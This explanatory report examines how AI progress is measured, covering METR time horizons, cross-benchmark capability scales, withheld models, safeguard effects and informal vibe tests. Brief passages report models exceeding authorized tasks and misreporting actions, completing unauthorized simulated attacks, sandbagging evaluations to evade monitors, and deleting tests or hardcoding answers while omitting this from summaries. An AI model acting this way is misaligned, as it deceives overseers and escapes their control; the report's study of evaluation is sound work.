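*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) suggests why the lower part of the scale may be especially unsteady. The study used the results of 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for models, without METR's assumption that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. GPT-4 1106's old and new horizons both lie in the 2-to-30-minute range, so its 57% drop may reflect only a small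 difference in measured ability. Models' horizons also passed through this range between 2023 and early 2025, so progress in those years would look faster when measured by time horizons than on a scale based on difficulty for models.

### The newest models at the edge of the suite

METR corrected its calculation again on March 3, 2026. Until then, the fitting procedure had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. This mattered most for strong models, which fail so few tasks that little data constrains the far end of the curve. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so it gives a longer horizon. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. The doubling times published in January predate the correction, so they are probably a little too short.

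METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, shows how weakly the data constrain time horizons at the upper end. The model occasionally failed very short tasks. When METR changed the data so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached 50% success at a longer task length.

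Fewer than 3% of the tasks can also change the estimate by hours. When METR left out the tasks whose text or solutions are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on several of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine.

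The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that one person's time is within a factor of about three of a task's true length in 80% of cases, and a researcher's guess is within a factor of four. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. The estimates for the longest tasks are likely to be too high, since a task can rank among the longest because it is long or because its estimate is much too high. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, although METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

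On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. No task in that suite takes longer than 30 hours. By August the chart still had no values for three leading models, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR says it lacks the capacity to test every notable release.

These problems affect individual horizons more than the trend. If METR had overestimated every human time by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to account for failed human attempts and uncertain times. Counting failed attempts changed the horizons by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The reanalysis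 is a pseudonymous blog post with code written mostly by AI, and it could not test one possible source of error. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the error would grow with task length and distort the doubling time too.

In November 2026, METR published results from new and much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities continued to improve exponentially. Some of the new tasks are open-ended and require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks let METR measure more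 capable models, but adding them changes the suite again, at a time when more of the older models are no longer available.

### Joining tests through the models they share

Ho and colleagues use no human times. Their method places models and tests on one scale by looking at which models took which tests and how well they did. They assume that model m's score on benchmark b follows

score = σ(α(C − D)),

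where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score.

Standard statistical models of exams use a similar formula for the chance that a person answers one question correctly. Ho and colleagues apply theirs to the average score on a whole benchmark, because few benchmarks have published results for each question.

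A small example shows how the linking works. Model A scores 20% on test 1, and model B scores 70%. Test 2 then replaces test 1. B scores 30% on it, and a newer model, C, scores 80%. A has been retired and never took test 2. If both tests have a slope of 1, the formula can be turned around with the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which converts a score p into a distance on the capability scale:

B − A = ln(0.70/0.30) − ln(0.20/0.80) = 0.847 + 1.386 = 2.233

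C − B = ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.30/0.70) = 1.386 + 0.847 = 2.233

C is therefore about 4.5 logits above A, although the two models never attempted the same task. That distance implies C would score about 96% on test 1.

The calculation depends heavily on B. If B's provider had changed the model behind its name before test 2, and the altered version scored 40%, test 2 would look easier than it is and C's lead over B would shrink to 1.8 logits. The slope matters even more. If test 2 has a slope of 2, the same difference in scores represents only half the difference in capability.

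| Assumption | C's lead over A | Score that C should get on test 1 |
|---|---|---|
| B stayed the same, equal slopes | 4.5 logits | 96% |
| B had drifted and scored 40% on test 2 | 4.0 logits | 93% |
| Test 2 has twice the slope | 3.4 logits | 88% |

A and C themselves are the same in all three rows. An error in B's second score also shifts the joined result of every later model that has taken only test 2, so it looks like a change in the pace of progress between A's generation and C's.

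Chance adds further uncertainty. If each test has 200 independent tasks and the four scores count as separate samples, the 95% margin of error on the 4.5 logits is about ±0.65. That is larger than the error from B's drift, so the drift would be hard to notice in the result.

Sharing more models between the tests makes the link much more reliable. If three models took both tests and were weighted equally, the same drift in one of them would shift the result by about 0.15 logits instead of 0.44. With a second shared model, the tester can also estimate the slope, which is impossible with B alone. If the second model is one logit ahead of B on test 1 and two logits ahead on test 2, test 2 is probably twice as steep. The tester can also give C the old test. A score of 88% would support the steeper slope, and 96% would support equal slopes. 200 tasks are enough to tell these apart fairly well.

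### What the linked scale measured

Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had a score, and the formula makes up for the missing ones. To make sure each model had enough scores to link it to the others, they left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. When they loosened this rule, more models got implausibly high or low capability estimates.

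Scores alone can't determine the zero point or the unit of such a scale. The predicted scores stay the same if you add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense language understanding, to zero and its slope to one. Other choices changed the results little. The fitted formula accounts for 86% of the variation in scores.

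On this scale, GPT-4's March 2023 version has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o has 1.77, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The rate barely depended on any particular benchmark. In 100 repetitions, each leaving out a random selection of benchmarks, the median rate was 0.54 and most results lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

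The researchers also looked for signs that companies tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks that developers report than on others, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress. A difference that size could easily arise by chance.

The method also suggests that progress sped up. The best-fitting pair of lines breaks in April 2024, rising 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 after. But in simulations with no acceleration, the same procedure detected one 38% of the time on average, and the measured speedup, a factor of 1.95, was slightly below the researchers' own threshold of 2. METR also found faster doubling from 2024 onwards, which supports this result, although both findings rely on many of the same models.

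The measured rate of progress also depends on which models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's review of Anthropic's internal data, which used the company's own index of benchmark results. Anthropic had reported that its progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. METR put the figure at 1.9 and said the difference arose because it had included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

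The scale is least reliable where few models connect the tests. When data from before 2023 are included, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 measures about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about 1.0, although to many users the first step seemed larger. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second step feel smaller, but warn that their values for early models are based on very little data. Including those models lowers the overall rate from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year.

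When nearly every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, the data can't show how much more capability a good score would require. Ho and colleagues suspected in December 2025 that this had led them to overestimate the difficulty of the hardest tests. Scores close to 100% are equally uninformative. Going from 97% to 99% is as large a step on the logit scale as going from 20% to 43%, but a few faulty questions can hide the improvement.

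A single number also hides differences between models of similar overall strength. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, than its capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted at recognising locations in photographs. The choice of benchmarks, which leans towards mathematics and reasoning, therefore favours some companies' models. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any data. Many of the scores also came from outside sources that used different harnesses. Google DeepMind, which develops some of the models on the scale, funded the work and employs two of the five researchers, but the code is public.

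The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method, in different units, to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. It gives GPT-5 about 150 points and GPT-6 Astra 167. Because the method estimates all models and benchmarks together, a new result can change the score of a model that nobody has rerun. OpenAI's o1 had 142.3 points in one of Epoch AI's tables and 142.7 in a later one. The change is small, since the leading score rises by about 14 points a year, but a quoted score still needs the date of its table.

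Ho and colleagues also convert capability, C, to METR's time horizon in minutes with the formula exp(3.69C − 4.58). For GPT-5 it gives about 181 minutes, between METR's old estimate of 138 and its new one of 214. If capability rises by 0.55 units a year, the horizon doubles in about four months, close to METR's 131 days. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers fitted the conversion to METR's own horizons. It still shows that a wide range of other benchmarks show roughly the same trend as METR's programming tasks.

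### Three policies for old scores

When a test's tasks or grading change, its maintainer has to decide what to do with the existing scores. The maintainer can rerun the old models, keep their old scores under a version label, or estimate how they would have scored on the new version.

Rerunning older models gives the most direct comparison. *Mizan* (2026), a benchmark for Iraqi Arabic, repeated its whole leaderboard after improving its test software and kept the replaced results on record. It also used the two complete rounds to measure how much scores vary between runs. The money and time required depend on the test. *GateTruth* (2026), which tests how well models write the code that describes computer chips, reran seven models for $8.88, while METR needs at least one to two weeks for each model.

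Retired models can't be rerun, and *GateTruth* used aliases to reach even its available models, so its later runs may have involved different snapshots. But its scoring can be repeated exactly from saved answers, so changing only the grading wouldn't require rerunning the models.

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) freeze old scores in *M-GATE*, a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages. Three language models grade the translations. New models are always tested with the current graders and sentences, and earlier scores keep the label of the version that produced them. The leaderboard never removes a score, and it marks models whose API the provider has deprecated. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) recommends separate version labels for the data, the code and the model, so that readers can tell which changed.

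Freezing old scores costs nothing and requires no estimates, but scores are then comparable only within a version. A model that scores 0.70 under one version may be better or worse than one that scores 0.75 under the next. Only models scored under both versions can connect them. *M-GATE* stores the full translations, so a new panel of graders could score a retired model's old output. That would connect versions with different graders, but not versions with different sentences to translate.

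Estimation can fill gaps that the other two policies leave. Claude 2.0 scores 1.40 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, which their conversion turns into a time horizon of about 1.8 minutes, even though nobody can run the model on METR's new tasks. But this estimate is based on Claude 2.0's general ability, so it will miss any unusual strength or weakness at long programming tasks. Estimated values also tend to make a trend look smoother than it was, so a chart should distinguish them from measured ones.

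METR's long trend combines the first two policies. It uses reruns for the later models and frozen values for the first three, which its chart marks in a mixed colour. A maintainer who plans to replace a test can avoid some of these compromises by running every model that is still available on both versions before dropping the old one. All of those models are then shared between the versions, so a change in any one of them distorts the trend much less.

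## Models the public cannot test

A trend line can only include models that someone could test. Companies decide which models outsiders can use, so a trend in public releases reflects those decisions. It can differ from the trend in the best existing models because companies hold some models back, safeguards stop public versions from doing certain tasks, and test results take time to appear.

### Models that companies hold back

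In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that only a consortium of technology companies could use it, through Project Glasswing. Amazon's cloud service also offered it, but only to organizations on an allow-list, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic said the model broadly outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, then two months old.

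The public got a model of this class on June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with extra safeguards. Until then, a chart of public releases would have understated what Anthropic's best model could do for about two months. METR's time-horizon chart includes Mythos Preview, so it is not purely a record of public releases. Anthropic has since deprecated Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest model in the line is still available only to vetted organizations.

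OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes internal tests in which the model went beyond the tasks it was authorized to do and sometimes misreported its actions. OpenAI never released it, and on November 17 released GPT-6.2 Astra instead (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

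A chart of OpenAI's best public models therefore goes straight from GPT-6 Astra in September to GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If GPT-6.2 Astra includes improvements first made for GPT-6.1 Astra, the chart shows them several weeks late. OpenAI's stated reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra concerned its behaviour, not its ability. If companies become stricter about behaviour, public progress can slow even while their research continues at the same pace. Leaving out unreleased models can change the measured pace, as METR found when it reviewed Anthropic's data.

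### One model with different safeguards

Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.1 to everyone but limits Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one underlying model with different safeguards, and describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the same way. The 5.1 pair presumably works the same way.

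Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that when Fable 5's safeguards blocked requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. A tester who scored those answers would have been measuring Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests but intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

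How much the safeguards affect a score depends on how many of the test's tasks they block. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports nearly equal scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. For two cybersecurity tests and one on protein design, it reports only Mythos scores, even in the columns headed Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1, so Fable customers can't expect to reproduce those results.

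Suppose a test has 100 tasks and the public version of a model blocks 20 of them. Without safeguards, the model would solve 80 tasks, including 16 of the blocked ones. Its public score depends on how the tester treats the blocked tasks:

| Treatment of the 20 blocked tasks | Public score |
|---|---|
| Count them all as failures | 64% |
| Accept answers from a weaker model that solves 5 of them | 69% |
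| Leave them out | 80% |

Leaving out the blocked tasks gives the right answer here only because they are as easy for the model as the others. If the model could solve only 4 of them, its true score would be 68%, but the tester would still get 80%. Without access to the unrestricted model, the tester knows only that its score is between 64% and 84%. If the safeguards block every task, the range is zero to 100%. A public score of zero then accurately describes what customers get but provides no information about the model's capability.

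Published comparisons can also leave out blocked tasks. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's note that Fable's result excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model replaced it. The lead could be larger or smaller on the full set.

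OpenAI's safeguards create a similar gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, but Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) says that the public version refuses more advanced cyber requests. OpenAI planned to give a group of testers access to the most advanced cyber capabilities first. It can also make the model refuse more requests from people it has flagged as potentially high-risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Two outsiders who run the same security test on the public version could therefore get different scores.

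Stricter safeguards can make a more capable model look worse than its predecessor. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI test that used recently disclosed weaknesses in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. GPT-6.2 Astra ran arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI tightened the default restrictions, and says the new model is less useful than the old one for permitted security work. An outsider who tested both public versions on such work could have found a decline.

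Vetted access removes only some of these limits. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI screened security requests with separate software, which it turned off for approved defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that the model itself still refused some requests that could help both attackers and defenders. OpenAI also offered selected users GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model built on Sol that OpenAI says it trained further for security work, so its scores can't be used as Sol's either.

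### How old are the models in published studies?

Even a model that everyone can use may be out of date by the time a study of it appears. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured this delay in 11,628 records published between January 2023 and June 2026 and listed in PubMed, an index of medical research.

The researchers' software searched each title and abstract for the names of model families, such as GPT-4 or Claude. Using a hand-compiled table, they dated each family by its latest release available when the paper came out. The lag is the number of quarters between the newest of these releases and the paper's publication. They could calculate the lag for 5,775 records, about half of the total.

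The average lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) in the second quarter of 2026. Some increase was to be expected, because a discontinued model family gets one quarter older every quarter. If researchers had kept studying the same mix of families as in 2023, the average would have reached 10.92 quarters. By switching to newer models, they offset about 56% of the growth in the lag.

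Randomised trials, the most rigorous studies, tended to test the oldest models. The median model age was 21 months in trials and three months in preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this mainly to the choice of model, because 62% of the trials but only 16% of the preprints named discontinued model families. Among studies of families still in development, trials tested models about as old as those in other study designs. But this comparison included only 22 trials, too few to rule out that the time trials take adds a moderate delay.

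The study may exaggerate the lag by putting ChatGPT in the same family as GPT-3.5. The 2,070 records that name either one have a median lag of eight quarters. A 2026 paper whose abstract mentions only "ChatGPT" may have tested GPT-5, but the study would apparently date it by GPT-3.5. This could also make trials seem to rely on old models more than they do, since half of those that name a model do not specify a version in the title or abstract.

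The name problem can't explain the whole increase. Among the 3,468 records that name a family with releases in 2024 or later, the lag grew by 0.24 quarters per quarter. Other choices in the study make the lag look shorter. For example, a paper that names GPT-4 gets the date of the newest GPT-4 release even if its researchers tested an older one. The study also misses models that papers name only in their methods sections, and PubMed covers computer science poorly. The study's results apply to medical research, and testers elsewhere can be much faster, as ARC Prize was with its same-day scores for GPT-6 Astra.

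### When a delay distorts the trend

A delay of constant length does not change the measured rate of progress. In this invented example, a company releases one model a year, and each scores 10 points higher than the last. The table shows when the test results appear.

| Model's release | Score | Constant delay | Growing delay | Shrinking delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2031 | 40 | July 2031 (6 months) | July 2031 (6 months) | January 2032 (12 months) |
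| January 2032 | 50 | July 2032 (6 months) | October 2032 (9 months) | October 2032 (9 months) |
| January 2033 | 60 | July 2033 (6 months) | January 2034 (12 months) | July 2033 (6 months) |
| Measured gain per year | | 10 points | 8 points | 13.3 points |

The models are identical in all three cases. With the constant delay, the results show a gain of 20 points in 24 months, which is the true rate. With the growing delay, the same gain takes 30 months to appear, so progress looks slower. With the shrinking delay, it appears within 18 months, so progress looks faster.

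The size of the error depends on how quickly the delay changes. In the middle case, the delay grows by 6 months over 30 months of publications, or 20%, so the measured rate is 20% too low. In the medical study, the average lag grew by 0.33 quarters per quarter. If that figure is right and models improved steadily, measuring progress by the publication dates of medical papers would have given only about two-thirds of the true rate.

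Testers can remove this distortion by plotting each score at the model's release date instead of the study's publication date. To do so, they need to know which version the researchers tested. About a third of the records of medical papers that named a model did not give enough detail in the title or abstract to identify the version. The newest models will also be missing from the chart until someone publishes results for them.

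Release dates do not account for how long a company holds back a finished model, which outsiders rarely know. OpenAI described preliminary evaluations of GPT-6 Astra on August 7, 2026, and began releasing the model on September 3, so it existed at least 27 days before its release. Public progress will look slower than progress inside the companies if they spend longer on safety testing with each new release, and faster if they rush releases to match a competitor.

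Even when the delay before release is constant, public models lag behind the best existing ones. If time horizons double every four months and companies always wait two months before releasing a model, the trend among public models has the correct doubling time, but the best public model's time horizon is always about 71% as long as the best existing model's.

### What evaluators with early access can add

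Some outside organizations can test models before release or without the usual safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did both with GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorized attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An ordinary customer could not have run the same comparison, because the tests were done without OpenAI's standard safeguards. The institute cautioned that the model's awareness of being in a simulation may have influenced some of its behaviour.

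METR's access to Mythos Preview and to Anthropic's internal data likewise let it include models that the public could not test. Early access can narrow the gaps caused by withheld models and safeguards, and evaluators who publish promptly can shorten the delay. But evaluators can test only the models that a company shares with them, and they may not discover everything those models can do. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately perform badly in evaluations without being detected.

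Access to models the public cannot test makes evaluators less independent. The company can decide who gets access, when, and to which version. An evaluator who wants to test the company's next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if nobody applies pressure. The UK institute published findings unfavourable to OpenAI, which is some evidence that evaluators with access can still publish criticism. But readers can't tell from published reports whether evaluators softened or left out other findings.

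Ordinary testers can't repeat a test on a model they can't use, and the version that evaluators tested may differ from the public one. Evaluators could reduce both problems by running the same tasks on the public version after release, then publishing both scores with the exact versions, dates and safeguards. Anyone could then check the public score, and the difference between the two scores would indicate how much capability outsiders couldn't measure.

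## Informal tests and personal impressions

Most people try a new model after its public release, without a benchmark. They ask it a few questions of their own and decide whether it seems better than the model they used before. In this kind of informal test, often called a vibe check, the same person chooses the prompts and judges the answers, without a fixed scoring rule.

### What people do when a release appears

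Many people test new models with a few favorite questions, usually ones that earlier models got wrong. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, the programmer Goedecke gives an example that used to be useful, which asks where a ball is if someone puts it in a box and puts the box in a pocket. Current models answer such puzzles easily, so testers need trickier ones. Goedecke thinks these are less informative, because many strong models fail some trick questions.

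Other testers repeat one drawing task. In *pelican-riding-a-bicycle*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) asks new models to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is a picture described in code, so the model has to work out where the pedals and the beak belong without seeing the drawing. In October 2026 Willison ran the prompt on GPT-6.1 Terra at its different reasoning levels. The drawing at the highest level cost 11 cents and took just over four minutes.

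Some people give new models work that earlier models failed at. One researcher wrote on LessWrong, a discussion forum, that he had tried new models on his own mathematical research every few months. From 2022 to 2024 they were no use to him, and he only lost time finding the errors in their proofs. Claude 3.7, from early 2025, was the first model that could answer questions about his notes with reasonable accuracy. Its proofs were still wrong, but it considerably shortened the time he needed to get back into a large project, which had usually taken between a day and a week.

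The slowest method is ordinary use. Goedecke often gives a model the programming task he is working on while he does it himself. He loses little time if the model fails, and has a second solution to compare with his own if it succeeds.

### A study of vibe-testing

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers about informal testing of language models. Of these, 82% said they had tested models informally, most often by trying tasks from their own work or by comparing two models' answers side by side. Asked how they judged the answers, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well the answer fitted into their work. 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The researchers recruited through social media, and only 6% of the volunteers were non-technical, so these percentages are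 weak evidence about users in general.

The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. Each one named a model, described at least one concrete task and gave a subjective judgment. The researchers used language models to pick out and label the individual tests, then checked the results. They chose the comparisons for variety, so the collection shows what kinds of test people run but not how common each kind is.

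Itzhak and colleagues conclude from the survey and the reports that people tailor both their tests and their judgments to themselves. Their tests vary in the kind of task, its difficulty, the background they supply, the role they give the model, and how much they leave unsaid. Their judgments can depend on tone, mental effort or consistency as well as correctness. Two people can therefore disagree about a release without either being wrong.

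To see how much this matters, the researchers automated the practice for short programming problems. They invented four users, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and had a language model rewrite each problem as each of them might have phrased it. Other language models then compared two models' answers from the user's point of view. If only one answer was correct, it won. Otherwise, the judges rated seven qualities, such as clarity, weighted differently depending on the user. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat the older GPT-4o.

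| Prompt | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 9% | 16% | 63% | 88% |
| Neutral rewording | 8% | 19% | 70% | 95% |
| Rewritten for the user | 94% | 77% | 97% | 82% |

The newer model looks far worse for beginners on the original problems, but it won almost every time once the prompts reflected what a beginner would want. In a similar comparison with another model, the researchers noticed that GPT-5.1 often gave short answers that went straight to the solution. So the first row may mostly reflect its default behaviour, while the last row may mostly reflect how it responds when the prompt makes the user's needs clear.

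GPT-5.1 rewrote some of the prompts and was one of the three judges, which could have biased the results. But in a contest GPT-5.1 did not judge, Gemini 3 Pro's win rate against a much smaller Google model also rose for the beginner, from 48% to 93%. The lack of human confirmation is a bigger weakness. Six graduate students agreed with the automatic judges on 89% of the original problems they checked, but agreement on the rewritten ones was low and the sample was small. The study therefore shows that rewording a prompt can reverse an automatic judge's verdict, but not that it would change real beginners' preferences.

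Its significance tests also look too lenient. The paper marks a 45% win rate as significantly different from an even split, but that difference would not be significant over 100 problems. The test must have counted several judgments of the same problem as separate observations.

### What real work can reveal

People's work includes tasks that no public benchmark covers. In March 2025, *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit* made this point about computer security. Romero (2025), in *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit*, names the writer as Dean Valentine, whose company used language models to find security flaws in software. Public tests gave a model an isolated piece of code or a small web application, but Valentine's product had to navigate a program too large for the model to read at once and work out what the program was supposed to protect.

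Valentine's team tried nearly every major release on this work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet brought a large improvement in 2024, and its next two versions brought small ones. No other new model made a significant difference, although benchmark scores kept rising. Most founders he had spoken to in other industries had the same experience. Valentine concluded that the reported gains did not reflect economic usefulness or general ability.

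Someone who did the same kind of security work replied that they had seen the same pattern. But they had not yet adapted the prompts to OpenAI's reasoning models, so they could not say whether those models lacked the ability or needed different instructions. Valentine's results may have the same problem, because a product built around one model can keep the next model from performing as well as it could.

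Another reply cited Kagi, a search company that tests models on questions it keeps private. In February 2025, GPT-4o scored 48.4% and GPT-4.5 69.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 43.6% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 53.2%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 62 questions, which would give each comparison a margin of error of about 17 points. Only GPT-4.5's gain exceeds that margin. The scores are evidence against Valentine's suspicion that leaked answers explained much of the progress, but they do not show that the models had become more useful for long jobs.

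Valentine's experience later changed. When a reader asked whether things had been different since Claude Opus 4.5, a reply that appears to be his said they were completely different and that the newest Codex models were finding remarkable vulnerabilities. This makes his earlier report about his own product more credible, because his tests could evidently detect an improvement when there was one. It also shows that generalising from that product to progress as a whole was risky.

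Real work also exposes faults that benchmarks do not test for. Valentine told models to report only security flaws that affected software in active use, but they kept adding speculative ones. A person in a chat can ignore these, but they cause serious trouble when a program passes the model's output to the next step. Another user complained that Claude 3.7 deleted tests, or replaced a calculation with a fixed answer, and left this out of its summary. A benchmark that checks only whether the remaining tests pass could count that as a success. Some users who complained that Claude had become worse in 2025 were noticing faults that Anthropic later confirmed.

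Private prompts remain useful even if the provider stores them, because the provider receives the questions without the correct answers, as someone pointed out in a reply to Valentine's post.

### Why impressions mislead

Testers usually know which model they are using, and they have often read the launch announcement. They can also mistake a pleasant manner for ability. One LessWrong commenter suspected that a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet owed much of its popularity to its personality. He had also found the reports from OpenAI's Deep Research dense and intelligent at first, then decided that most of them were shallow. Goedecke worries about the opposite mistake. He would struggle to think of a model that talked like GPT-4o as very smart, even if it were.

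Users change their habits as models change. The researcher who found Claude 3.7 useful began taking many more notes because they had become more valuable to him. When Claude 4 later helped him turn a rough idea into a proof, he thought the model was better, but acknowledged that he may also have given it a clearer task and better notes. He could have separated the two effects by giving the older model the same task and notes.

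People also choose which results to publish. Suppose 100 people each compare two equally good models on ten prompts. The chance that at least one of them sees the newer model win nine or more is 66%. If only that person posts the result, readers see a large win for the newer model that came from chance alone.

Prompts can also become famous enough for developers to train on them, and Willison's pelican is an obvious candidate. Dylan Castillo's *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (2026) reports that the drawings are often among the most popular comments when Hacker News, a technology forum, discusses a new model. To check whether developers had trained for the prompt, Castillo combined eight animals with six vehicles. According to Willison's summary (2026), seven models drew each of the 48 combinations three times, and two other models helped grade the drawings.

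If a company had trained its model on the picture of a pelican riding a bicycle, the model should draw it better than its other drawings of pelicans and bicycles would suggest. Castillo found no such advantage. GLM-5.2 came closest, but the effect was small and not statistically significant. The models also drew pelicans no better than other animals, and bicycles no better than other vehicles.

The comparison cannot detect training on SVG drawing in general, which would improve all 48 drawings. Willison notes that Google's staff have worked specifically on SVG drawing and have boasted about their pelicans. A better pelican from Gemini may therefore show only that the model has improved at SVG drawing.

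### Why a verdict can take months

Goedecke argues that nobody knows how good a model is when it comes out, including the company that built it. He distrusts benchmarks because companies compete on them and always find some that favour their new model. He distrusts quick informal tests because they do not involve the skills real work requires. He is left with trying the model on real work, which is slow because the tester has to understand each problem well enough to judge the model's solution. If the model turns out to be poor, much of that effort is wasted.

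Even then, a tester may be unable to judge a model that is better at the task than they are. Goedecke compares this with chess. He would lose both to a chess program from the early 1980s and to a modern one with about twice the rating. Judging only by his own defeats, he would conclude that chess programs had stopped improving around the time they began to beat him. Users might likewise see rapid progress and then a plateau even if language models improved steadily.

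Testers can compare chess programs by having them play each other, and they can also check some language model output without relying on impressions. For example, a tester can run a program they could not have written, and a mathematician can check a proof that someone else found. Perceived progress is more likely to plateau where a person has to judge quality by feel, as with an essay or a business strategy.

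How long real work takes to give an answer depends on how many comparisons the tester needs. Suppose a new model beats the old one on 7 of 10 private prompts, with no ties. A two-sided sign test uses the same coin-toss calculation as the exact test in the earlier 200-task example. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible outcomes. Of these, 120 give the new model exactly seven wins, 45 give it eight, 10 give it nine and 1 gives it ten. Doubling the total to include equally large wins for the old model gives

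p = 2 × (120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 0.34.

| Prompts won by the new model | p |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.34 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.11 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.02 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.002 |

If two models are equally good, a ten-prompt comparison will still produce a 7–3 split or a more lopsided one about a third of the time. Only nine or ten wins are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A tester who uses ten prompts will also miss most real improvements. If the new model is truly better on 70% of such prompts, it will win nine or more out of ten only 15% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that advantage, the tester needs about 50 prompts, which takes ten weeks at one real task per working day.

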